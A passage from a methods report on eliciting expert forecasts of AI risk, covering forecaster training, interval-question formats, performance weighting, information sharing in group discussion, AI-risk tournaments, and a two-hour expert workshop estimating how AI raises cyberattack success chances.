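The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some of the team's volunteers to a training module of about 45 minutes. The module taught them to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from several sources, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. The volunteers then forecast political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

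The table shows the average Brier scores of people who worked alone. The project used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Time of forecast | Untrained, year 1 | Trained, year 1 | Untrained, year 2 | Trained, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
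| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Training reduced the scores by 6% to 10%, a modest gain. For comparison, a forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a 53% chance would score 0.44, and one who always gave it 55% would score 0.40. Another module, which taught people to imagine alternative futures, also helped in the first year, but less.

The project continued the experiment for two more years, and the training never took more than an hour. Among people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, probability training improved scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four tournaments. Trained forecasters were ahead at the start and end of each tournament, so the benefit lasted for most of a year. Nobody knows how long the benefit of a single session would last, because people could reopen the module and those who returned stayed in the trained group.

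In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of the principles they had used for each forecast. Their forecasts were most accurate when they had used comparison cases. None of the principles about politics was clearly linked to better accuracy, and one of them, looking for other political perspectives, was associated with worse accuracy. This part of the study was not randomised, and better forecasters may use comparison cases more often. Still, the results suggest that an AI workshop should use its training time to teach probability and cover AI in the background reading.

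### AI experts with one afternoon to spare

The project's forecasters answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second. Most questions closed within months, and the forecasters could see their scores and a leaderboard. A panellist in an AI workshop may answer 20 questions and never learn the answers to the important ones. Both trained and untrained forecasters received feedback, so feedback alone cannot explain why the trained ones did better. It may have helped them apply what they had learned, but they were already ahead early in each tournament, when few questions had closed.

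Discussion may also provide some of the same benefits as training. In the second year, training made little difference to people who worked in teams. Their last-week score was 0.16 with or without it, although trained teams had done better than untrained ones in the first year.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, found no formal proof that training improves judgements in structured elicitations. The usual advice to train participants is based on practical experience and some studies of undergraduates. An hour of training is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and the best available trials suggest that it helps. The organiser can also give participants quick feedback by asking them to play the public calibration game described in Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*.

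Training can also shift a whole panel's forecasts in the same direction. One tournament question asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, so the answer was yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned the same scores.

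We should expect forecasts based on base rates to score badly sometimes, because unlikely things happen, so one surprise does not discredit the method. But the base rate for an unprecedented AI disaster depends heavily on which comparison is used. A trainer who uses "technologies that have wiped out humanity" as the example gives the panel a base rate of zero. Participants should choose their own comparisons, and the trainer's examples should be unrelated to AI catastrophe.

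### How much statistical knowledge helps

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people, mostly young psychologists, to use the IDEA protocol to predict whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Before the workshop, participants took a 22-question quiz on statistics and earlier research into replication.

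People with higher quiz scores made more accurate predictions, but the correlation was statistically significant only after discussion. Most of the correlation came from the statistics questions. Each additional correct answer to those questions was associated with a Brier score 0.009 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wintle and colleagues call this effect small, but four more correct answers would correspond to almost a third of the gap between the best and worst participants.

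Knowing how often earlier findings had replicated mattered less. This base rate gives everyone a better starting point but doesn't help them tell a strong study from a weak one. An AI panel likewise needs both people who know the base rate and people who can judge whether a particular test result is sound. The quiz measured what participants already knew, so the study doesn't show that an hour's teaching would have the same benefit. An organiser can use a short quiz to decide what to teach, but 25 people are too few to justify using it to reject candidates.

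### Giving everyone the same question

Suppose the question is whether AI will "contribute to" an event that kills more than a million people. One panellist counts any pandemic whose instigators asked a chatbot for textbook biology, while another counts only disasters that would not have happened without AI. If the first answers 10% and the second 1%, they may still agree about what will happen and differ only in how they read "contribute to".

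Organisers can check whether participants understand a definition the same way by having them classify a few borderline cases in private and then compare their answers. This is better than asking "Does everyone understand?", which seldom reveals a difference because people who read the definition differently would all say yes. If participants split on a case, the organiser rewrites the definition before anyone gives a numerical estimate.

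Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies where possible. For example, "How likely is a hospital to run short of ventilators in a flu pandemic?" becomes "Out of 100 hospitals, how many would run short within a month?" Participants can then give a range with a clear meaning, which they can't do for the probability of a one-off event, such as an AI catastrophe this decade. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for bounds on such a probability, because this may make people consider reasons for higher and lower answers, though they acknowledge that few researchers have tested this benefit. They would use only the best guess in later calculations.

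### The four-step question

In the IDEA protocol's four-step question, experts give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence, in that order. The older three-point format sets the confidence level in advance, and the expert has to find bounds that fit it.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step version on samples of 21, 24 and 34 specialists, who predicted disease rates or numbers of marine invertebrates. Once converted to a common 80% level, their intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. The specialists were still overconfident, but much less so than those in previous studies. In two of the samples, the four-step format also appeared to work better than the three-point one, with a standardised difference of 0.61, though the uncertainty ranged from 0.04 (almost no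 effect) to 1.18 (a very large one).

If errors followed a bell curve, intervals that contain the true value 68% of the time would need to be about 29% wider to contain it 80% of the time. The format therefore reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

The order of the steps matters less than the procedure's designers hoped. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned members of the public to give their best guess before or after the other three answers. Starting with the best guess did not make people's intervals narrower, which casts doubt on the idea that they anchor on it. In eight of nine comparisons, the order had no significant effect on the accuracy of best guesses. Pooling the three experiments showed a small benefit from giving the bounds first, with average errors of about 20 points instead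 of 22. An organiser who needs the bounds anyway can therefore ask for them first without making the best guesses less accurate.

To convert an answer to an 80% interval, the analyst uses two formulas:

**new lower bound = B − (B − L) × 80/C**

**new upper bound = B + (U − B) × 80/C**

L and U are the participant's lower and upper bounds, B is the best guess and C is the stated confidence. Suppose an emergency planner answers the ventilator question with a lowest value of 10, a highest of 50, a best guess of 20 and a confidence of 60%. To convert this to an 80% interval, we multiply the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower distance grows from 10 to 13.3 and the upper from 30 to 40, so the interval runs from about 7 to 60.

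The planner should check that interval, because the formula assumes that an interval's width grows in proportion to confidence. Under a bell curve, moving from 60% to 80% confidence requires multiplying the width by 1.52, but the formula multiplies it by 1.33. A calibrated planner's converted intervals would therefore contain the true value only about 74% of the time. The distortion is small when stated confidence is near 80%. In the experiments by Mandel and colleagues, stated confidence averaged about 74%, so the conversion would lower a calibrated person's hit rate by roughly two percentage points. Their participants' converted intervals contained the true value only 62% to 67% of the time, so most of that overconfidence was real.

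A different exercise can encourage people to consider a wider range of values. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), participants saw the whole range of possible answers divided into bands and gave a probability for each band. They still considered a broader range when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals, so the exercise is a useful warm-up for the four-step question.

### Test questions and performance weights

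Test questions can both measure experts' skill and give them practice. *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors* describes a workshop on natural resources in which experts drew an ellipse along a scale from 0 to 1. The ends marked their lowest and highest estimates, and a point inside marked their best guess. They then stated their confidence that the ellipse contained the true value. They answered the test questions and the real ones in the same way, so the test also trained them.

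When an organiser uses the scores to weight experts by Cooke's method, each weight depends on both calibration and informativeness, and very poor calibration can reduce it to zero. Suppose three experts put a risk at 2%, 5% and 20%. Their plain average is 9%. If they receive weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 based on their answers to a few test questions, the published risk would be 4.7%, just over half the plain average.

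Good evidence from other fields supports weighting experts' judgements by performance. Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 63 professional studies with 322 experts, and report that performance-weighted results are usually better calibrated and more informative than equally weighted ones. They advise against basing weights on self-ratings, peer ratings or citations.

A handful of test questions gives little evidence of how well calibrated any one expert is. With ten questions, an expert whose 80% intervals contain the true answer 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. An overconfident expert whose intervals contain it only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting eight or more. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, reanalysed a Japanese study on geological disposal in which 21 experts gave 90% intervals for 16 test questions.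 The best expert's intervals contained 14 of the answers, which was still too little evidence to declare that expert well calibrated. Dharmarathne and colleagues conclude that a sound statistical test needs more than 50 questions, while most workshops can manage 10 to 30. Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts, are also unstable with fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions.

For AI, finding suitable test questions is even harder than finding enough of them. Hanea and colleagues want test questions to resemble the real ones, use the same format and cover each field involved, but no test question closely resembles one about an AI catastrophe. Questions about old benchmark results test memory, while a company engineer may already have seen results due next month, which would otherwise test judgement. Evaluators could share unpublished results with the organiser, and hospitals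 or health agencies could supply unpublished data for the parts of the question about emergency response.

Weighting experts by their test scores is therefore easiest to defend when the organiser has split the question by expertise and uses each test's scores only for the part that test covers. The organiser should also publish the equally weighted result, so that readers can see how much the weighting matters.

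### How the answer format moves an AI estimate

In a public survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people gave far lower probabilities of human extinction when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement of its 2022 tournament put the difference at a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

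The comments also suggest that the odds version included examples of very unlikely events. If so, the examples may have anchored people's answers, and the format alone might have had less effect. Percentages can also anchor answers, since people mostly use them for chances between 5% and 95%. Someone who means "possible but extremely unlikely" might write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. The survey therefore doesn't show which format gives more accurate answers.

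An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller than it was on the public and still be enormous. Even a tenfold effect would exceed the roughly eightfold gap between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI.

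The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows that question wording affects AI researchers' forecasts, at least of dates. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some researchers to give the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and others to give the probability of this by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years when researchers gave years, and within 34 years when they gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

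Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. When answers from both formats were combined, researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Part of the gap may come from other differences between the questions. Only researchers asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

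Wording had less effect on estimates of extinction or a similarly severe disaster. Three versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. In one group of researchers, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that people would lose control of AI and that this would cause the disaster. In another group, 47% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause it in any way, even though this broader event must be at least as likely. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it might also arise because a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine. All three versions asked for a probability in the ordinary way, so the results don't show how experts would respond to odds.

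Experts are probably less sensitive to format than the public, but nobody has measured how much less. An organiser can test a panel's sensitivity by asking a random half to give first estimates as percentages and the other half to give them as "1 in N". Everyone then sees their own answer in the other format and can change it. Even with eight people in each half, a difference of several orders of magnitude would be obvious. For dates, each person can answer both ways and reconcile the results before submitting an estimate.

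### A 60-minute training session

This session fits into the first online meeting of the 16-person workshop, before anyone makes a private estimate.

| Minutes | Activity | Advice for the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Explain how participants will answer and how the analyst will combine their estimates. | Give no example probability for an AI disaster. |
| 5–15 | Participants privately sort four borderline cases into those that count and those that don't, then compare. | Rewrite the definition if people split on a case. |
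| 15–23 | Each person estimates the chance that a new railway line will open on time, using two different sets of past projects. | Ask why the two base rates differ. |
| 23–28 | Participants divide 100 points among bands covering every possible answer to the practice question. | Ask what could put the answer in the bands with the fewest points. |
| 28–40 | They answer the practice question in four steps, convert their answers to 80% intervals and see the true figure. | Ask for reasons before revealing it. |
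| 40–48 | They rewrite 2%, 0.1% and 0.004% as 1 in 50, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 25,000, then practise the reverse. | Use bare numbers, since examples such as lightning deaths could become anchors. |
| 48–57 | They privately answer three test questions whose answers will arrive before the final report. | Keep the answers for scoring. |
| 57–60 | Take questions and send out the real ones. | Remind people not to discuss their estimates yet. |

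The practice question is about overconfidence: "Good Judgment Project forecasters sometimes said they were 100% sure during the first fifth of the time a question was open. What percentage of those forecasts were right?"

Suppose a participant puts 5 points below 70%, 15 between 70% and 80%, 30 between 80% and 90%, and 50 above 90%. In the four steps, the same person gives a lowest value of 75, a highest of 98, a best guess of 90 and a confidence of 70%. Converting this to an 80% interval means multiplying the distances from the best guess by 80/70, or about 1.14. The 15 below becomes 17 and the 8 above becomes 9, so the interval runs from 73 to 99. The points give nearly the same range. If they are spread evenly within each band, 10 lie below about 73 and 10 lie above 98.

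Mellers and colleagues report that the true figure was about 70%, just outside the interval. The trainer should not tell the participant to widen every range after one miss, because well-calibrated 80% intervals miss one time in five. It is more useful to ask what would have justified a lower estimate. These forecasters made their predictions early, and many did not update them when the news changed. Those who were 100% sure in the last fifth of the time a question was open were right about 90% of the time. When a panellist feels certain about AI ten years from now, there is far more time for something unexpected to happen.

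## From private estimates to group discussion

The members of a panel together know more than any one of them, and discussion is supposed to pool that knowledge. Experiments with small groups show that it often fails to, because people talk mostly about what everyone already knows. Averaging the private estimates without a discussion also gives too much weight to evidence the whole panel has read, because that evidence affects every estimate, and too little to a fact that only one person knows.

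### Facts that only one person knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students to choose among three invented candidates for student president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good points, while B and C had four each. All three had four bad points, and the remaining facts were neutral. Students read about the candidates, stated a preference in private, and then met in groups of four to agree on a choice.

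In some groups, everyone read the complete profiles. In the others, each student read only part of them, although the group together had every fact. Each of these students saw all four of A's bad points but only two of A's eight good ones, and no two students saw the same two. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because people can see the best choice only by combining their facts. In one version, the partial profiles made B look best to everyone. In another, they favoured B for half of the group and C for the other half, which the researchers hoped would start a useful argument.

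| What the students read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial profiles favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial profiles favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion did not help the students with partial profiles, even though the researchers warned everyone that group members might have different information. In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner had started with the most support or tied for the most. The seven groups that chose A from partial profiles all happened to start with at least two members who preferred A. After the discussion, students with partial profiles remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had known beforehand.

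Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of eight, a fact that everyone knows has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.8⁸), while a fact that only one person knows has a 20% chance. In a group of four, the figures are 59% and 20%, so a larger group widens the gap. People also prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour.

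A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups in it were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members than when everyone had all of it. If that is an odds ratio, as is common in meta-analyses, and 80% of fully informed groups solve a task, about a third of groups with split information would solve it. *Consilience* (2026) reports that these groups also discussed substantially more common information than unique information.

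These figures come from something close to a worst case. Researchers design hidden profiles so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, whereas in a real panel they may well point to the right one. The "best" candidate was also only the one with the most favourable evidence, since nobody could check who would have made a good president. But an AI panel has the same structure whenever everyone has read the same ten pages and only the hospital's security chief knows how long repairs take.

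Repetition makes the problem worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people mention and repeat shared arguments more often, and that listeners fail to allow for the repetition. If three panellists cite the same test of an AI system, it can feel to listeners like three pieces of evidence.

### Counting the same report ten times

An average of private estimates can count the same evidence several times, even without any discussion. Suppose ten experts estimate how many days organisations take to repair a serious software flaw. They have all read a report on ten organisations that took 30 days on average. Each expert also knows of ten other organisations from their own work, and across the panel these took 50 days on average. Each expert gives the two sources equal weight, so the panel's average is 40 days.

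The panel has evidence on 110 organisations. Ten averaged 30 days and the other hundred averaged 50, so the pooled average is (10 × 30 + 100 × 50)/110, or about 48 days. Each expert gave the best estimate they could from what they knew, but averaging their estimates gives half the weight to the report on the ten organisations, which contains only one eleventh of the evidence.

The general formula, from Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, is

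**pooled estimate = (ms + ℓΣtᵢ)/(m + nℓ)**

where the shared source has m observations with an average of s, and each of n experts has ℓ private observations with an average of tᵢ. A bigger panel makes the gap larger. With 40 experts, the plain average would still be 40 days, but the pooled estimate would be 49.5.

An analyst who has only the final numbers can't undo the double counting. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight given to an expert's estimate applies to both its shared and its private parts. Palley and Soll therefore also ask each expert to guess the average of the other experts' estimates. In the example, an expert whose own estimate is 40 would expect the others' private cases to average about 40 too, and would guess that their estimates average (30 + 40)/2 = 35. The panel's average estimate is 5 days higher than its average guess,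 which shows that the shared report is pulling the estimates down.

Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds this difference to the average once, which gives 45. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) adds it twice, which gives 50. Both are closer to 48 than the plain average is. Rilling compared the methods in twelve sets of experiments where people estimated things such as calories, grocery prices and the bias of a coin. The larger correction was more accurate than the plain average in all twelve, significantly so in ten. The typical error fell by 9% for calories but by less than 1% for early-round basketball games. The crowds had about 50 to 165 people, and the mathematical guarantee behind the method holds only for large crowds, so a 16-person panel may not get the same benefit.

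The method also assumes that the experts' private evidence is independent, which is doubtful in AI. For example, the experts could have heard about their "private" cases from the same few colleagues.

| Source of the private cases | Different organisations in all | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert knows a different ten | 110 | 48.2 days |
| Two sets of ten, each known to five experts | 30 | 43.3 days |
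| All ten experts know the same ten | 20 | 40 days |

In the bottom row, the plain average was already correct. If the experts didn't realise that they had all heard about the same organisations, they would still guess 35 for one another, and the correction would wrongly raise the estimate to 45 or 50. AI experts read many of the same papers and test the same few leading models, so a lot of what each expert regards as personal knowledge may be shared across the panel.

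The corrections need more caution when the question is about catastrophe, for two further reasons. First, Karger and colleagues report that people strongly concerned about AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If a panel's estimates average 10% and its guesses about one another average 12%, the two corrections give 8% and 6%, even if the only problem is that people have misjudged their colleagues. Second, in Palley and Soll's experiments with coins, the minimal pivot helped least when the true chance of heads was close to 0 or 100%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe may well be close to zero. An organiser could publish a corrected figure as a check, but it shouldn't replace the average. Asking people where their evidence came from is more useful, because it shows which row of the table applies to the panel.

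### Bringing private evidence into the room

Averaging a panel's private opinions doesn't combine the evidence behind them. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who judge whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each would privately vote guilty by two facts to one, and any average of their opinions would give the same verdict. If they shared all their evidence, they would have three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

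Participants need to form their opinions separately, or they will have less private evidence to share. The strongest evidence for private first estimates comes from Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, restricted what users could see for randomly chosen stocks. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and the site began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015.

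A private estimate also has a drawback, because it gives people a position to defend. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list biased recall among the causes of failure with hidden profiles, since people best remember the facts that fit their initial preference. The organiser can reduce this risk by asking for evidence with each estimate. Each participant could write down two facts that the others may not know, including one that points away from their own estimate. A 2004 research review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, summarised in *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, offers some support for this. People who had to recall relevant information before a meeting mentioned more of the facts that only they knew.

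The review also found that groups share more information when members know about one another's expertise. A facilitator can therefore circulate a list of what each person knows about (the security chief, for example, knows about repair times in hospitals) and call on each person in turn. This makes a particular person responsible for raising each fact and is much more specific than asking whether anyone has anything to add.

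Splitting the reading is riskier, but it prevents one misleading report from influencing everyone. In the earlier example, ten experts each moved halfway towards a figure that was 12 points too high, and the expected squared error of their average rose from 10 to 38.5. If the organiser had instead given five pairs of experts five different reports, each typically wrong by 12 points but in unrelated directions, the expected squared error would have been 9.7. The gain would be small if all five reports relied on the same test results.

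But splitting the pack also creates a hidden profile on purpose. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify the culprit in an invented crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were split. The acquaintances pooled their information, but the strangers mostly combined their opinions. Most members of a mixed AI panel will be strangers, so the safest plan is to give everyone the common pack and split only the longer supporting reports. Each report could go to two people from different fields, with both names on the facilitator's list, so that the panel doesn't lose it if one of them drops out.

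Disagreement at the start may also help, although the evidence is mixed. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups whose members favoured different candidates did no better. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later ran a larger study with 135 groups of three, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, and found that disagreement before discussion improved decisions. A panel whose members start with different views therefore has a somewhat better chance of finding what they have missed.

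Between the two rounds of estimates, participants need to see one another's reasons as well as their numbers. Giberson, in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, describes an experiment in which people saw others' estimates and then answered again. Their answers became more alike, but the average became no more accurate. Codenames help people judge a reason on its merits, and Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend them to keep people from deferring to senior or talkative colleagues. Once the security chief has explained how hospitals repair their software, everyone can still guess who wrote the comment about it. But the estimates can stay anonymous, and that matters more.

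Marcoci and colleagues also defend the IDEA protocol's practice of averaging private estimates instead of making the group agree. The student groups had to settle on one candidate, and the candidate who was ahead at the start usually won. A panellist who can submit a different number in private has less reason to give way. In the 16-person workshop, each group of eight could spend the first 40 minutes hearing one piece of evidence from each member, for five minutes each, before anyone argues for a number.

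### Four months of debate

The 2022 tournament also tested whether long discussion reduces disagreement about AI risk between prepared opponents. Its experts and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views.

They find this puzzling if the participants were impartially weighing clues about a distant future, because exchanging evidence should then have brought their views closer together. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. A forecaster may have to explain a bad forecast about next year to colleagues, but not one about 2100.

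Several participants offered more ordinary explanations in online comments. By the time the experts and superforecasters began to exchange views, they had been working for months and some had lost motivation. No rule required them to post on the forum at that stage. One participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated questions, and had wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. The participant who raised fatigue thought that other causes mattered more, including that experts tended to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them, and wondered whether working in rival teams had made people stubborn.

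### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The 22-person follow-up project, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, removed some of these obstacles. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

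| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group's median moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The debate may explain little of even this small movement. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. The institute had also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again.

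The participants did identify what they disagreed about. They differed on how long it would take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant area and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes mostly involved alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes involved the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An answer that would reassure or alarm one group would therefore often leave the other unmoved. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed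 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find better questions, and collected 75 that an organiser could use.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

Fatigue probably reduced the exchange of views in 2022, but it doesn't explain the result in 2023. The sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their minds. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried working that long, though, and the concerned participants' 31 hours came to only about four hours a week.

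Weak incentives are harder to rule out, because both projects had them. No organiser can reward people in time for being right about 2100. Rewards for accurate short-range forecasts or persuasive arguments are imperfect substitutes, since people can earn them without reconsidering their beliefs about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found moderate evidence that the groups had not misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who compared the summaries noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out an important claim, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The concerned group had begun its own summary with this claim.

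Because of that omission, two panellists could agree on every number in the discussion and still give very different estimates of the chance of disaster. Suppose the outcome depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, so that the chance of all five happening is 33%. A panellist who thinks disaster requires all five would put the chance of disaster at 33%, while one who thinks survival requires all five would put it at 67%.

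The institute found more support for differences in worldview as an explanation. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species led to the extinction of others, as when humans reached most continents and large mammals died out. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader pointed out that this willingness may not be a general habit of mind, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

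One reader took the sceptics' resistance as strong evidence against the concerned group's arguments, since those arguments had failed to persuade capable people with good forecasting records. That reasoning is somewhat weaker now that superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress. The participants' cruxes suggest that social influence matters too, since one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

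Worldview is the best-supported explanation, but the term is partly a label for whatever the other explanations fail to account for. It also suggests that the remedies for hidden profiles will not produce agreement in such groups, because those remedies bring out missing facts and these participants had already spent weeks exchanging facts. To find out whether a panel's disagreement comes from missing facts or from worldview, a facilitator can ask each side to summarise the other's case and then correct the summary of its own. If the corrections add new facts, more discussion is worthwhile. If both sides accept the summaries and keep their estimates, the remaining time is better spent on finding cruxes than on another round of argument.

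The published result also has to show when the panel is split. If eleven people answer 0.12% and eleven answer 20%, the arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 1.5%. Nobody on the panel gave either answer, so the organiser should report the two groups' estimates separately, along with the disagreements that explain the difference.

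## A worked case: estimating how AI changes cyberattack risk

Few AI workshops are publicly documented in enough detail for an outsider to follow them from the first invitation to the final estimate. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has run two that are, both on how much AI helps cybercriminals. The first was the two-hour pilot mentioned earlier, which Murray and colleagues described in March 2025. The second, reported in December 2025, took participants weeks.

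### A two-hour pilot

The pilot covered one stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group tries to create malware (harmful software) and get it running on the company's systems. The organisers wanted to link the group's chance of success to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty. For each of five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a group with full access to the model would succeed.

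Murray and colleagues invited 20 people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, from think tanks, universities, research labs and government, and paid $200 to those who could accept it. Eleven agreed to come, nine took part, and two of those left after an hour. The organisers excluded two others after conversations confirmed they had misread the question. That left answers from seven people on the two easiest puzzles and from five on the rest.

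Participants had little time to prepare. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make a private estimate, five minutes for discussion and two and a half minutes to revise. The organisers had written the descriptions with an AI model's help, and one of Cybench's creators had checked them. Participants also received a baseline from professional forecasters in another study, who put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The organisers split participants into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation.

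The table shows the average final estimates, calculated from the published answers.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% | 7 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% | 7 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% | 5 |

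Group A settled on the argument that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B settled on the argument that the puzzles are tidy, isolated problems, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. On the hardest puzzle, the three people left in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two left in group B both answered 38%. The overall average was 58%, which was not close to any individual answer.

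Discussion may have pushed the groups apart, but they may also have differed from the start, since the organisers did not assign people at random and the groups were tiny. The private first estimates can't show which happened, because from the second puzzle on, everyone had heard their own group's arguments. One member of group B said of a first estimate on the last puzzle that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to how realistic it was. An organiser who wants independent first estimates has to collect all of them before any discussion.

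The order of the puzzles may also have affected the estimates. Participants saw the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some said this made them inclined to raise their estimate each time. The 25% baseline was probably an anchor too, as every final estimate for the easiest puzzle was between 25.5% and 30%. The organisers gave everyone the same baseline because they wanted to know how much AI adds. But if the true baseline is 10%, the final percentages are probably too high, even if the experts judged AI's contribution well.

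The short discussions cleared up at least one apparent misreading. One participant gave 75% for the easiest puzzle, then revised it to 30% five minutes later. But other ambiguities remained, and participants wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant once or every time.

### Fifty estimates for one kind of attack

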